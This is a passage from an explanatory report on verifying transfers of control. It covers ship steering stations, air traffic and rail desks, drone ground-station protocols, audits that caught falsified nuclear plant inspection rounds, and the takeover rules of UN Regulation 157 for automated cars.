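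| Moment | Time left before the corner, at a steady 10 knots |
|---|---|
| The transfer begins | About 229 seconds |
| Test straight after a 30-second walk across the bridge | About 199 seconds |
| Latest useful test, on the assumptions above | About 100 seconds |
| The master first uses the port lever | About 49 seconds |

On these assumptions, the master pulled the lever about 50 seconds too late, although he could have tried it two and a half minutes earlier. If the crew had needed twice as long and the ferry twice the distance, he would have had to test the lever at least about 200 seconds before the corner, so only a test made as soon as he reached the port station would have been early enough.

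The calculation also assumes that the retry works. If it fails, the ferry needs room to turn away using only its steering, which is a reason to test even earlier. A written procedure could set a point on the crossing by which the engine must have responded to the new station, and require the master to turn away from the wharf if it has not.

### The BBC Africa: tests that passed too early

The crew of the ship BBC Africa tested the steering before leaving a Houston terminal on 25 August 2023. According to Bartlett (2026), in *Two carriers collide in shipping channel causing damage worth $1.1 million*, the second officer turned the rudder fully both ways from the main console and again from the port bridge wing. A few minutes before departure, the captain moved it 5 to 10 degrees each way from the wing. The steering worked in every test, and the captain told the pilot so.

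The ship left at 10:03, steered from the bridge wing. The pilot released the escort tug, and the pilot and captain ordered control moved to the centre of the bridge, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB* (2025). The chief officer pressed the button there and the "in command" light came on. The pilot ordered 10 degrees of starboard rudder, and the helmsman turned his wheel, but the ship hardly turned. The pilot ordered 20 degrees, then hard to starboard. By then the rudder was 30 degrees to port. The light had gone out, and the chief officer pressed the button several times to bring it back.

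According to Marine Link's *Steering Micro Switch Failure Led to Houston Collision* (2025), the captain regained control of the rudder with the emergency override after about a minute. At its reported speed of up to 6.8 knots, the ship could travel up to about 210 metres in that time. It struck the moored bulk carrier Common Faith at 10:12.

The tests before departure had shown that each station could move the rudder, but not that the rudder would still respond to the centre console after a transfer from the wing. The investigators thought that a small switch in the wing's steering lever had probably failed, so the fault apparently lay in the station that had just given up control. A release test checks whether a station still affects the rudder after giving up control, but it might have missed an intermittent fault, and technicians could not reproduce the failure afterwards. The cause remains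 uncertain because the operator replaced the suspect parts before anyone could test them fully.

The pilot's first order was in effect a response test, but the bridge team seems to have judged the result by the ship's heading. Two more orders followed before anyone recognised what the rudder was doing. A deliberate test straight after the transfer, with someone reading the rudder indicator aloud, would probably have saved some of that minute. The pilot could also have kept the tug attached until the test succeeded.

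No test at the moment of handover protects against a part that fails five minutes later. The National Transportation Safety Board therefore recommended drills in recovering steering. It also found that the crew's delay in using the emergency procedure contributed to the collision.

### A desk that responds to someone who does not understand

An air traffic controller who sits down and presses the radio switch passes any response test immediately, because the microphone works and the pilots obey. But the controller may still not know that two of the aircraft are converging.

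*Study Report on Factors Affecting Handovers* (Fassert and Bezzina, 2007), written for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, summarises how the British provider NATS studied handovers in London. An earlier analysis had found a disproportionate number of errors at the start of shifts. In 1999 researchers watched and filmed handovers at the London centre and found that they lasted 25 seconds on average. Controllers had no formal training in handovers, and each did them differently.

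The controllers said they needed about two minutes after taking over to "get the picture", meaning to fully understand the traffic. On video, most senior controllers needed 3.26 minutes on average, nearly eight times as long as the handover itself. They therefore took responsibility before they fully understood the traffic, and underestimated how long they took to understand it.

From October 2000, NATS tried a checklist for four months. The average handover lengthened to 45 seconds, incoming controllers asked more questions, and outgoing controllers handed over fewer unfinished plans. Serious incidents linked to handovers also fell, but Fassert and Bezzina caution that confirming this would require data from a longer period. Even at 45 seconds, the briefing ended well before most people would have had the picture.

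*En Route Operational Errors*, an American study, cites similar evidence from a review, which found that a relatively high percentage of controllers' errors occurred in their first ten minutes at a position. This could be partly because every spell at a position includes a first ten minutes, but only long ones last into a second hour. The percentage becomes strong evidence only when someone divides the errors at each stage of a spell by the time controllers spent in that stage.

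The social side of the handover can hide the problem. A Portuguese controller described chatting about football with a colleague while one handed the other a sector with only two aircraft in it. The incoming controller, a former student of the outgoing one, asked no questions. One aircraft had changed course to avoid bad weather, and the other had never reached its cleared height. Seconds after the handover, the aircraft were too close together, and the incoming controller had to issue an emergency instruction.

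In a Canadian case, a controller who needed an immediate break gave his replacement a short briefing and left the room. He did not mention that one aircraft was flying at a level meant for traffic in the opposite direction, and that aircraft lost safe separation from another. A checklist was at the desk, but neither controller used it, and no rule required them to.

The person handing over a ship's lever can leave once the engine has responded and the release test is done. An outgoing air traffic controller should stay for several more minutes and has to pay attention during that time. Some air traffic providers require the outgoing controller to remain until the incoming one clearly has full command, according to SKYbrary's *Handover/Takeover of Operational ATC Working Positions/Responses*. Asking the incoming controller to point out the next conflict and explain how to resolve it would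 be a useful test of understanding, because "All clear?" invites a yes.

Railway control desks have the same weakness. In a New Zealand incident investigated by the Transport Accident Investigation Commission, two successive handovers of a train control desk did not reveal every train movement in the area. The Commission found that a trainee, and then the next controller, had each assumed responsibility before fully understanding where the trains were. The second handover was another chance to find the missing movement, but a controller who starts from the previous controller's account also starts without whatever it omits. Checking each train against the desk's own displays and the drivers' reports would be slower, but it would not depend on what the previous controller remembered.

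The commission could not tell whether the practice was confined to that incident, and asked for an outside review. It also found that the roster rules alone could leave a controller fatigued at the start of a shift. A tired controller may pass on and repeat every item correctly and still be unfit to work the desk.

### Why confirmations never finish the job

An operator handing a drone to another ground station may have only a radio link that sometimes loses messages. The operator sends "you have control" and waits. If no answer comes, either the message or the reply was lost.

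Computer scientists know this as the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray described in 1978 in *Notes on Data Base Operating Systems*. Two generals are camped on opposite hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone is destroyed. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends "attack at dawn" but will not attack without knowing that the message arrived. The second sends a confirmation but does not know whether it arrived, and so wants that confirmed too.

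More messages do not help. Suppose that some fixed exchange guarantees a joint attack, and take the shortest such exchange. Its last message may be lost. The general who sent it cannot tell whether it arrived, so that general attacks in either case. The other general must then attack even without the last message, or the first would attack alone. A shorter exchange without that message would therefore also work, which is a contradiction. The only remaining possibility is that the generals attack without exchanging any messages, which neither is willing to do.

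Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses explained in 1990, in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, what the generals lack. A fact is common knowledge if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Consider a handover:

- when the offer arrives, the receiver knows about it;
- when the receiver's reply arrives, the giver knows that the receiver knows;
- when the giver's confirmation arrives, the receiver knows that the giver knows that the receiver knows.

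Each message that gets through adds one level of knowledge about what the other side knows, but a perfectly coordinated attack requires infinitely many levels. So no finite exchange over a link that may lose any message is enough.

The result rules out certainty but allows very high confidence. If a link loses one message in ten at random, all five copies of a message are lost only once in 100,000 attempts. But losses are often not random, and a hill between the aircraft and the antenna would block all five copies.

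A handover also differs from the generals' attack in that its two ways of failing are seldom equally bad, which engineers can use. If the giver gives up control when sending the offer, a lost offer leaves nobody in control. If the giver keeps control until a reply arrives, a lost reply leaves both sides believing that they are in control. The second failure is much less dangerous when the equipment accepts commands from only one of them.

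### Passing control of a drone

MAVLink, an open set of messages that many small drones and their ground stations use, handles the problem in this way. The drone keeps the deciding value, the identity of the one ground station whose commands it accepts, and broadcasts it about once a second. If station B wants to take over from station A, the exchange runs as follows:

1. B sends the drone a request for control.
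2. If A has already allowed takeovers, the drone accepts B's request at once. Otherwise it rejects the request and notifies A.
3. A's operator may release the drone or allow a takeover. If A does not reply within a set time, which can be from 3 to 60 seconds, B's request counts as refused.
4. If A allows a takeover, B has ten seconds to request control again, after which A withdraws the permission.
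5. When the drone accepts B, it changes the stored value and names B in its broadcasts.

A is the default holder, so it keeps control if no message arrives. The time limits prevent B from using an old permission to take over long after A's operator has forgotten about it. Computer systems use expiring permissions for the same reason.

| Message lost | Who has control | How the doubt ends |
|---|---|---|
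| B's request | A | B gets no answer and asks again |
| The drone's notice to A | A | The request runs out of time |
| A's permission | A | The broadcasts still show that takeovers are not allowed |
| The drone's acceptance of B | B | The next broadcast that arrives names B |

The two operators still cannot reach common knowledge, but they no longer need it, because both can check the same source to see who has control. After the loss in the last row, A's operator may have stopped flying before B's has started. That gap normally lasts until a broadcast gets through. It is shorter if A's operator keeps flying until the broadcast names B, and B's operator then performs a response test.

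The messages determine only who has control. The two pilots have to arrange the rest of a safe handover themselves, including making sure their controls match. A protocol of this kind would have transferred the Predator at Nogales to the second console even with the lever still in the position that cut off the fuel.

A default holder also can't help if its link has failed permanently, so the equipment needs a default action as well. American federal rules require a remotely controlled locomotive to cut its power and apply the brakes if the operator's signal is interrupted for a set period of no more than five seconds. A stopped locomotive can wait while the crew works out who has control, but an aircraft has to keep flying, usually on a programmed route like the Predator's.

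## Which records and audits reveal a false handover afterwards?

A crew that skips the response test can still log that the port station has control. A month later, nobody can repeat the test because control has moved many times since. An auditor who doubts the entry has to find other evidence of what happened.

Auditors usually compare the handover record with a second record that the signer did not write. If a relieving engineer signs for the engine at 14:02, but the control system's log shows the bridge in command until 14:30, one of the two records must be wrong. The auditor can then ask the engineer about the discrepancy, which the signed form alone would not have revealed.

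### What a second record can contradict

| Second record | What an auditor can learn from it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Door-access data | Whether the signer's card opened the door to the room | Whether the signer looked at anything inside, or walked in behind a colleague |
| Equipment event log | When a station took command or a valve moved | Who was at the controls, and whether they understood |
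| Voice recording | What people said and seem to have believed | Silent acts, and what the equipment did |
| Voyage data recorder, a ship's version of a flight recorder | How the voices on the bridge fit with the ship's movements | Settings that nobody connected to the recorder |

None of these records shows directly whether the receiver was ready. A roster shows how long a controller had been on duty, but not whether the controller understood the traffic.

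The second record must also come from a separate source. An event log that stores the command sent to a valve instead of the valve's position has the same flaw as the indicator light at Three Mile Island, which showed only that the command to close the valve had been sent.

Auditors should compare the equipment log with the other records in both directions. They can find failed transfers by checking each signed form for a matching change in the log. To find unintended transfers, they have to check every change of command in the log for an order, announcement or form that explains it. Nobody on the Jack Edwards filled in a form for the transfer to the aft console, so a search of the paperwork would not have found it. When people only believed that a transfer had happened, as on the Radisson, there is neither a form nor a change of command. The auditor then needs to compare the equipment data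 with recorded voices or the crew's own account.

### Door records at Seabrook

On 1 March 1992, a shift superintendent at the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire checked whether staff were doing their assigned work. An auxiliary operator had to walk through parts of the plant at set intervals, inspect the equipment and log the result. The superintendent compared the operator's log with the security department's computer records of card-key entries and found that the operator had written "SAT", for satisfactory, against some areas he had not entered, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 92-30* (1992).

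The plant's owner set up an independent team, which interviewed staff and managers and examined security and operations logs going back to the start of the full-power licence. The team found more discrepancies. Some broke the plant's technical specifications (the binding limits in its licence), and some involved licensed operators.

Other plants then made the same comparison. Random checks at Haddam Neck found no discrepancies. At Millstone, several operators had not completed rounds they had logged, and the company widened its check to every operator of that grade. Random comparisons at Oyster Creek also found false entries. Across Seabrook, Millstone and Oyster Creek, at least one person lost their job, several resigned and others were suspended.

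The comparison worked because the door records were not written by the operators and had been collected by the security department for another purpose. Such a comparison can expose only a person who stayed away. The same notice describes two technicians at the Vogtle plant in Georgia who did not follow the procedure for testing part of the system that shuts down the reactor, then made up the calibration data. If they were in the right room, their card records would have looked normal.

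The NRC sent inspectors to see how widespread the problem was and reported the results in October 1993 in *Verification of Plant Records (Generic Letter 93-03)*. About 30 sites had at least one mismatch between door records and logs. The people responsible included operators, contractors who were supposed to watch for fires, and technicians who measured radiation.

A mismatch did not always mean that someone had lied. Some operators thought their signature confirmed only that somebody had done the round. At one site, operators could not reasonably finish the rounds in the time allowed, partly because they had to change into and out of protective clothing repeatedly. Door records could show that an operator had missed a room, but managers had to study the work itself to learn that the schedule was impossible.

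### Copied readings and a yellow placard

False rounds continued after the 1992 notice. Between August and October 2016, at least 13 operators at Vogtle entered data in an electronic log for areas they had not visited, and the NRC proposed a $145,000 penalty. In April 2019, the NRC issued a notice of violation to Waterford 3 in Louisiana, where operators had repeatedly failed to tour every required area.

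A more recent case, at the Hatch plant in Georgia, depended on a different second record, earlier radiation readings. A senior technician had to measure radiation in assigned areas, and the plant used his results to inform people about to go in. The company noticed that some of his 2021 readings were identical to earlier ones from the same places. He admitted in writing to submitting four surveys without walking through the areas, and said he had felt unwell or been busy. He also said that reusing old figures close to his own was common practice, but investigators found nobody who confirmed this.

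The company found four more false surveys in its dose records. Technicians wear devices that measure the radiation they receive, and the technician's device showed a lower dose than he would have received by surveying those places. Other technicians who surveyed the same places had received the expected dose, so a faulty estimate is an unlikely explanation. The NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Office of Investigations Report 2-2023-003 and Apparent Violation* (2024) lists eight occasions between August and November 2021. In August 2024 the NRC issued the technician a notice of violation for deliberate misconduct and issued another to the company.

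Staff at the River Bend plant in Louisiana caught a false entry that door records would probably have missed. On 1 September 2019, the shift manager attached a bright yellow placard to an alarm panel before an experienced operator and a trainee made their rounds. The experienced operator walked past the panel and two others with his head turned away, pointed towards them and called out their numbers followed by "panel checks". The trainee took this to mean his colleague had checked them, and entered satisfactory readings on a handheld device. Neither had looked at the panels or seen the placard, according to the NRC's *River Bend Station* (2021).

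The experienced operator was required to check every reading that the trainee entered, so two people appeared to have confirmed each one. The NRC's *2021 Reactor Actions* (2021) records that the agency judged the incomplete round a willful violation but proposed no fine. A card reader at the door would have shown only that both men were in the area.

### Observation, later tests and repeated values

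The placard worked without an observer, which is an advantage because people take more care while someone watches, and even an unannounced observer becomes visible on arrival. At several plants, NRC inspections found that operators who had to do two rounds in one shift did the first rigorously and the second much less formally. This suggests that a visit is most useful during the second round, since an observer who came only for the first would have formed too good an impression. Observation does show things that no log contains, such as where people look. A hidden placard tests just one panel, and operators may warn each other once one of them has seen it.

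An auditor can also run a response test after a claimed handover. The result is strong evidence of who has control now, but weaker evidence of who had it when the officer signed, because someone may have since completed or reversed the transfer. The longer the auditor waits, the weaker that evidence becomes. Investigators at Three Mile Island faced this problem with the closed feedwater valves.

Auditors can search records for repeated values without visiting the site. In September 1999, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) reported that someone appeared to have falsified checks on the diameter of fuel pellets made at Sellafield, according to POST, the British parliament's science office. *The misuse of spreadsheets in the nuclear fuel industry* describes how workers copied spreadsheets of earlier measurements and changed the lot and batch numbers to make each copy look genuine.

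The search can also raise false alarms. The environmental news site edie reported that investigators had found three lots of fuel delivered to Japan whose data sheets, each with about 600 measurements, were too similar. BNFL accepted that some data sets were duplicated but denied that the later findings were further falsifications.

Whether a match is suspicious depends on how often honest readings repeat. If a gauge is coarse and the plant is steady, an honest reading might have a one-in-three chance of equalling the previous one, so a single match is little evidence of falsification. If a survey has ten such readings that vary independently, all ten would match by chance in only one of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, surveys. But readings in a steady plant often stay the same together, which makes a full match much more likely. At Hatch, the repeated figures gave the company a reason to look further, and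 it established the falsification from the technician's admission and the dose records.

Identical times can show that someone signed a whole page at once, since twelve inspections in different buildings cannot all have happened at 14:10. However, a handheld device that stores entries and uploads them together can give twelve genuine inspections the same time, so the auditor has to know whether the log records the time of entry or of upload. This kind of search also misses anyone who varies the numbers and spaces out the times.

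### How many handovers to examine

If both records are on computers, a program can compare every entry. Listening to recordings or interviewing crews takes longer, so auditors usually examine a sample. Let p be the share of handovers that are false, and suppose that the auditor recognises every false one in the sample. A handover chosen at random is genuine with probability 1 − p. All n handovers in the sample are genuine with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

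probability of finding at least one false handover = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of handovers are false, an audit of a sample of 50 handovers has about a 64% chance of finding at least one false one. A 95% chance requires a sample of 149.

If an audit of 50 handovers finds no false ones, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8%, because even at that rate one such audit in 20 would find none. For larger samples, 3 divided by the number of handovers audited closely approximates this upper limit.

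The calculation changes if the auditor sometimes fails to recognise a false handover. Let s be the chance of recognising one in the sample. The formula becomes 1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ, and for p = 2% it gives these results:

| Chance of recognising a false handover (s) | Chance that 50 samples reveal at least one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64% | 149 |
| 50% | 39% | 299 |
| 20% | 18% | 748 |
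| 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

The bottom row describes an auditor who checks only whether forms are complete. This auditor will pass every false form that is fully filled in, no matter how many forms they read, as happened with the surgical checklists that showed full compliance.

Auditors can also mistake genuine handovers for false ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 handovers (2%) are false and 980 are genuine. If a comparison with door records wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones, because a card reader failed or a colleague held the door, there will be 49 false alarms. Even if the comparison also catches all 20 false handovers, about seven in ten of the flagged entries will be genuine. Auditors should therefore talk to the staff involved and check other evidence before accusing anyone.

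The sample must be drawn at random from all the handovers. An auditor who examines every handover on a Tuesday morning has a large sample but learns little about Sunday nights. When the sample is a large share of a small total, the formula slightly understates the chance of finding a false handover. If two of 100 handovers are false, a random sample of 50 will include at least one of them about 75% of the time.

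The same arithmetic explains why the NRC's count of about 30 sites cannot be used to rank the plants. If 0.5% of entries were false at every site, a site that checked 50 entries would have a 22% chance of finding a mismatch, and one that checked 500 would have a 92% chance. The NRC warned that sample sizes differed and that some plants had far more doors with card readers than others.

### When the clocks disagree

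An officer signs at 14:02 that the engine has responded at the port station. The equipment log shows the port station taking command at 14:05, so the officer seems to have signed three minutes early. But if the equipment's clock is four minutes fast, the transfer happened at 14:01 and the officer signed truthfully.

An auditor can find the difference between the clocks by comparing the times of an event that appears in both records. If the officer logged a fire alarm at 13:30 and the equipment logged it at 13:34, the equipment's clock is about four minutes ahead. People often round the times they write by hand, so comparing several events gives a better estimate.

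Some uncertainty remains even after this correction. If one clock may be wrong by up to two minutes and the other by up to one, the auditor cannot tell which of two events came first unless their recorded times differ by more than three minutes. Intervals measured on a single clock are more reliable. Two inspections logged 90 seconds apart, in rooms a four-minute walk from each other, are suspicious even if the clock is an hour out.

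### What a digital signature proves

To sign a log entry digitally, software condenses the entry into a short string called a hash, then uses the signer's secret key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone later changes a single character of the entry, the hash changes and the check fails.

A tamper-evident log also protects the order of its entries, because each entry contains the hash of the one before it. If someone alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41, so they have to rewrite every later entry to hide the change. A person who controls the whole log could do that or delete the latest entries, so an outside party should regularly receive a copy of the newest hash.

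With both measures, an auditor can tell whose key signed the entry and whether anyone has changed it since. The key identifies the signer only if nobody else can use it. A colleague who knows the password can sign in their name, just as one soldier took the online training for a whole squad. The time on the entry is also only as reliable as the clock that supplied it, unless an independent service adds its own timestamp.

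Neither a digital signature nor a tamper-evident log proves that an entry was true when someone made it. If the River Bend trainee had signed his readings digitally, the signature would have been valid even though nobody had looked at the panels. At Balasore, a tamper-evident log could have settled the suspicion that someone changed the records after the collision, but it could not have shown whether the signals worked when the reconnection memo was issued. It also would not have contained events that nobody entered.

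A log entry is stronger evidence if the equipment supplies part of it, such as the station in command and the shaft speed at signing. The signer then can't write that the port station has control when the equipment shows another station in command. The auditor still has to trust the sensor, which is also a problem with recorders in automated vehicles.

### Who should audit, and where

The Seabrook superintendent worked in the department he was checking, and he knew which areas the operator should have visited. But a supervisor may not want to discover that the rounds take longer than the time allowed, especially if he drew up the schedule. An outsider has less reason to avoid that finding and may notice things the staff now overlook, but may not know what a normal round looks like. Supervisors could reasonably compare records often, while outsiders visit less often and choose their own samples.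 Someone other than the people under audit should hold the second record, as Seabrook's security department did.

An outside auditor who stays in the office achieves little. TAIC's *Maritime inquiry MO-2025-203* (2026) describes how a seafarer on the bulk carrier Thor Nitnirund suffered serious head injuries in Cook Strait on 20 March 2025. The crew were using a mooring winch to recover two chains that had washed over the side. A sling holding the improvised lifting gear broke at less than half the load it should have withstood, according to MarineLink's *Improvised Lifting Operations Led to Serious Injury* (2026).

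The ship's rules required a risk assessment and a meeting before the work. The crew met in the cargo office instead of at the work site, but a form stating only that the meeting had taken place would have been true and would not have shown this. The damaged sling was not in the ship's register of lifting gear, so an auditor who checked only the items in the register would have missed it. The operator's audits had not found that the crew applied the rules poorly. TAIC drew the lesson that audits should test how crews apply procedures on board, not only whether they complete the forms.

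In an anonymous case from CHIRP Maritime, a confidential safety reporting programme, the captain of a large yacht invited an audit during a delivery voyage. The audit found that some procedures in the yacht's extensive manuals referred to an electronic chart system the yacht did not have, and that some of the text appeared to be unchecked AI output. Nobody had held an emergency drill before the audit, so the crew carried out fire and abandon-ship drills during the visit, according to SuperyachtNews' *CHIRP Report*. CHIRP wants regulators to put more weight on verifying "work as done".

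Neither case involved a transfer of control, and two cases are too few to tell how many audits check only the forms. But the same weakness appeared on the Aratere, a ship where control was at issue. According to Infomarine's *New Zealand accident investigators release updated report on 2024 ferry grounding*, safety audits were not being done properly before the ship grounded, and managers ashore did not see that practice on the bridge was drifting. An auditor checking handovers on such a ship should watch one from the bridge, ask the officer to show who has control, and compare the answer with the equipment log.

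### Does checking drive honest reporting underground?

People who expect punishment may stop admitting that they missed a check. An operator who used to write "not done, no time" may instead swipe into the room, leave without doing the check, and log it as done, so that the door records match the log. Managers would then know less about the plant, even though their records looked better. The Army officers who hid their training shortfalls did much the same because they feared standing out.

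The cases since 1992 do not show how common this is. Vogtle and Waterford had false rounds long after the whole industry knew about the door comparisons, so the threat of detection did not end the practice. But nobody has counted how many operators became more careful, or how many honest admissions disappeared.

The response to a discrepancy probably matters more than the comparison that reveals it. In 1993 the NRC sent notices without fines to the plants with false logs, partly because the companies had found the false entries themselves and acted on them. This gave companies a reason to keep looking for false entries. Staff had less reason to speak up, because their companies had already disciplined them and the NRC warned that it might act directly against individuals in future. At River Bend, the company temporarily disqualified both operators, including the trainee who had misunderstood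 his colleague.

Managers can make it easier for staff to be honest. Forms should have a place for "not done" and the reason, and staff should not be penalized for using it. They should also know which records auditors compare and what happens after a mismatch. According to Nuclear Engineering International, investigators of the BNFL case could not establish a motive but pointed to a tedious job, a badly designed workplace and an easily manipulated data system. Disciplining the workers would not have fixed these problems.

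Auditors can compare the number of "not done" entries with the number of missed rounds in the door records. If the door records show missed rounds every month and nobody ever logs one, people are hiding them. If the two numbers roughly match, staff are still reporting honestly, and managers can fix the schedule instead of looking for culprits.

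## How can a handover between a person and an automated system be checked?

An automated driving system can give up the steering instantly and log the second it did so, but the driver needs longer to take over. Senior air traffic controllers in London took more than three minutes to understand the traffic after sitting down, and a driver who has been reading also has to find out what the surrounding cars are doing.

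When an automated vehicle hands control to its driver, acceptance and readiness need separate checks, because the driver can accept control with one movement of the hand well before being ready to use it. A human controller handing over to another person can check readiness by asking a question and noticing a hesitant answer, but an automated system has to rely on sensors, such as a camera pointed at the driver's face.

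Readiness is easier to check when a person hands control to a machine than the other way round, because the machine can test itself and reject the handover. But the person may press the button and not notice the rejection, which would leave nobody in control.

### How a car asks its driver to take over

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake a car for long periods without driver input. The regulation first entered into force in January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record. The first version limited these systems to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h. The systems may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

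The system starts only if the driver deliberately switches it on, is belted in and is available to take over. Its self-check and its recorder must also be working. If it will not start, it must at least show the driver that the system is unavailable.

The car issues a transition demand to give control back to the driver. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does nothing. For roadworks, bad weather or a fault, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem.

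| Time since the demand began | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a picture of hands and a steering wheel, adds a sound or vibration, shuts off entertainment on its own screens and keeps driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the warning stronger, with a vibration or other signal that the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre": turns on the hazard lights and brakes to a stop |
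| After stopping | Switches the system off and stays put until the driver moves the car |

The car keeps control until the driver responds, as a ferry master should keep a hand on the old lever until the new one works. If nobody responds, it stops. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, a driver who does nothing for ten seconds is carried 361 metres. The car should then brake at no more than about 4 metres per second squared. With v for the speed, the distance from the demand to a standstill is:

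10 × v + v² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 361 + 163 = 524 metres

A car at 130 km/h therefore has to request a takeover more than half a kilometre before a motorway exit, unless it slows down during the ten seconds. It can't give the same notice of an obstacle, because the regulation requires its sensors to detect at least 150 metres ahead at that speed, a distance the car covers in about four seconds. The automation has to do the braking itself in that case, and the driver gets ten seconds' notice only of problems that can wait that long.

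After a severe failure, however, the car may begin its stop at once, and it may no longer be able to do everything the regulation normally requires. Stopping is also risky, because a system that cannot change lanes will stop in its own lane, with traffic coming up behind. A system that can change lanes may head for the hard shoulder.

### Present, available and attentive

While it drives, the car must also keep checking that someone can take over. Regulation 157 sets three standards for this, each stricter than the last.

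| Standard | Evidence the car accepts | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The driver is in the seat with the belt fastened | A transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles |
| Available | At least two signs in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of a control only the driver can reach | A warning, followed within 15 seconds by a transition demand |
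| Attentive | Eyes on the road or the mirrors, or the head turned mainly towards the driving | Taking hold of the wheel does not by itself end the automation |

A driver watching a film can be available without being attentive. The car must stop a film playing on a built-in screen, but the requirement does not cover a phone in the driver's hand.

The time limits add up. Suppose a driver falls asleep just after giving two signs of being available, and the car uses the full 30 seconds, then the full 15 seconds of warning, then waits another ten seconds before braking. At 130 km/h, it would travel just over two kilometres and stop about 64 seconds after the driver fell asleep. The automation would be driving throughout, and a system that detected the driver's closed eyes could act sooner.

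During a transition demand, gripping the wheel gives the driver control only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive. But the driver can also take over by steering firmly enough, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. The steering force and duration required must depend partly on the driver's attention, but a startled driver who grabs the wheel and brakes takes control without a gaze check, because the system lets the driver override it at any time.

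Once the system is off, the car must not switch to a lesser assistance mode that keeps steering, because the driver could easily mistake that mode for the full system. The car may, however, gradually reduce its steering help so that the driver gets used to the task again, much as an outgoing controller stays at the desk for a few minutes.

### Why hands on the wheel are weak evidence

Drivers usually take back control in well under ten seconds. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found an average takeover time of roughly 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking at something unrelated to driving. They were quicker in urgent situations and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, but most drivers on a real motorway would not have had that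 recent practice.

Takeover time normally ends with the driver's first action, such as touching the wheel or the brake, so it measures how quickly the driver accepts control. *Transition to manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014), a driving simulator study, examined how well drivers controlled the car after that. The automation switched off either at regular intervals or when drivers had looked away from the road for too long. Drivers steered more steadily, after a lag of about ten seconds, when it switched off at regular intervals. In both conditions, they needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in its lane. A driver who responds in three seconds may therefore be formally in control for half a minute before controlling the car well.

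The clearest evidence against relying on hands-on-wheel checks comes from *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), by Trent Victor and colleagues. They had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track. Reminders kept the drivers' hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, and the researchers had explained the system's limits to some of them. At the end, a stationary car or a large bag appeared in their path, and the automation did not deal with it. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

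All 21 drivers would have met Regulation 157's standard for attention. They apparently saw the obstacle but mistakenly expected the car to avoid it. The experiment shows that a driver can pass checks by both a camera and a sensor in the wheel and still rely on the car to act. The 28% does not estimate how often drivers would fail under the regulation, because nobody in the experiment received a transition demand, which addresses that mistaken belief.

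How the driver handles the car is a better sign of readiness. The automation could compare the driver's steering with the lane and keep helping until the two agree. This would be a [response test](#) spread over half a minute, but the car may be unable to run it if it is handing over control because its own sensors have failed.

### What the car's recorder proves

Every car with such a system must carry a recorder that stores each change of control. It logs when the driver switched the system on, when and how control went back to the driver, and every transition demand with its cause, such as a planned event, a fault or an unavailable driver. It also logs minimum risk manoeuvres, detected collisions, and any time the system weakened or ignored the driver's input, which the system is allowed to do if that input is about to cause a crash. Each entry has a date, a time accurate to within one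 second, and a way to identify the software version.

The data must survive a crash and be protected against tampering, and the system will not start unless the recorder works. An investigator can therefore usually establish who had control at the moment of impact, which nobody could do from the paperwork on the Jack Edwards. A vehicle at 130 km/h travels 36 metres in one second, so the order of events may matter more than their recorded times. The regulation requires entries that share a time to show which came first.

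The required entries do not include where the driver was looking, so the recorder's data can show that a handover happened without showing that the driver was ready. The entries cover four ways for the driver to end the automation: using the off switch, steering, braking while holding the wheel, and accelerating while holding the wheel. They omit the case where an attentive driver only takes hold of the wheel during a transition demand, although manufacturers may record more than the minimum.

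The recorder is also not independent, because it stores what the driving system reports about itself. If the system wrongly registers a hand on the wheel, the log will contain a takeover that never happened. An auditor needs evidence from outside the system to check the log against, such as a passenger's account, footage from another car's camera or marks on the road.

### What the global rules of 2026 add

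On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the two texts as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Countries write the Global Technical Regulation into their own laws, while the UN Regulation lets one country's approval of a vehicle count in others, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT.

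Regulation 157 covers lane keeping on motorway-like roads, while the new rules cover automated driving in general, including vehicles with nobody available to take over. For systems that rely on a person, AUTOCRYPT reports that the vehicle must verify that the person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody responds, the vehicle has to bring itself to a safe state.

How much this adds depends on what counts as readiness. A proposal to amend the draft, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), described the evidence as the driver looking at the area relevant to the driving task. The drivers who crashed on the test track would also have met that standard. The proposal also called for mandatory images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. Images of the road would help with the recorder's lack of independence, since an investigator could compare them with the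 system's own entries.

The draft that went to the vote also requires manufacturers to make a documented case that their system is safe and to report on its performance after sale. These reports could show how often drivers on the road fail to respond to a transition demand, which simulator studies cannot measure.

### HMNZS Manawanui: the autopilot was still on

In a car under Regulation 157, a driver can take control from the automated system by steering hard enough. On the New Zealand navy ship Manawanui, the crew moved the thruster controls, but this had no effect because the autopilot was still engaged.

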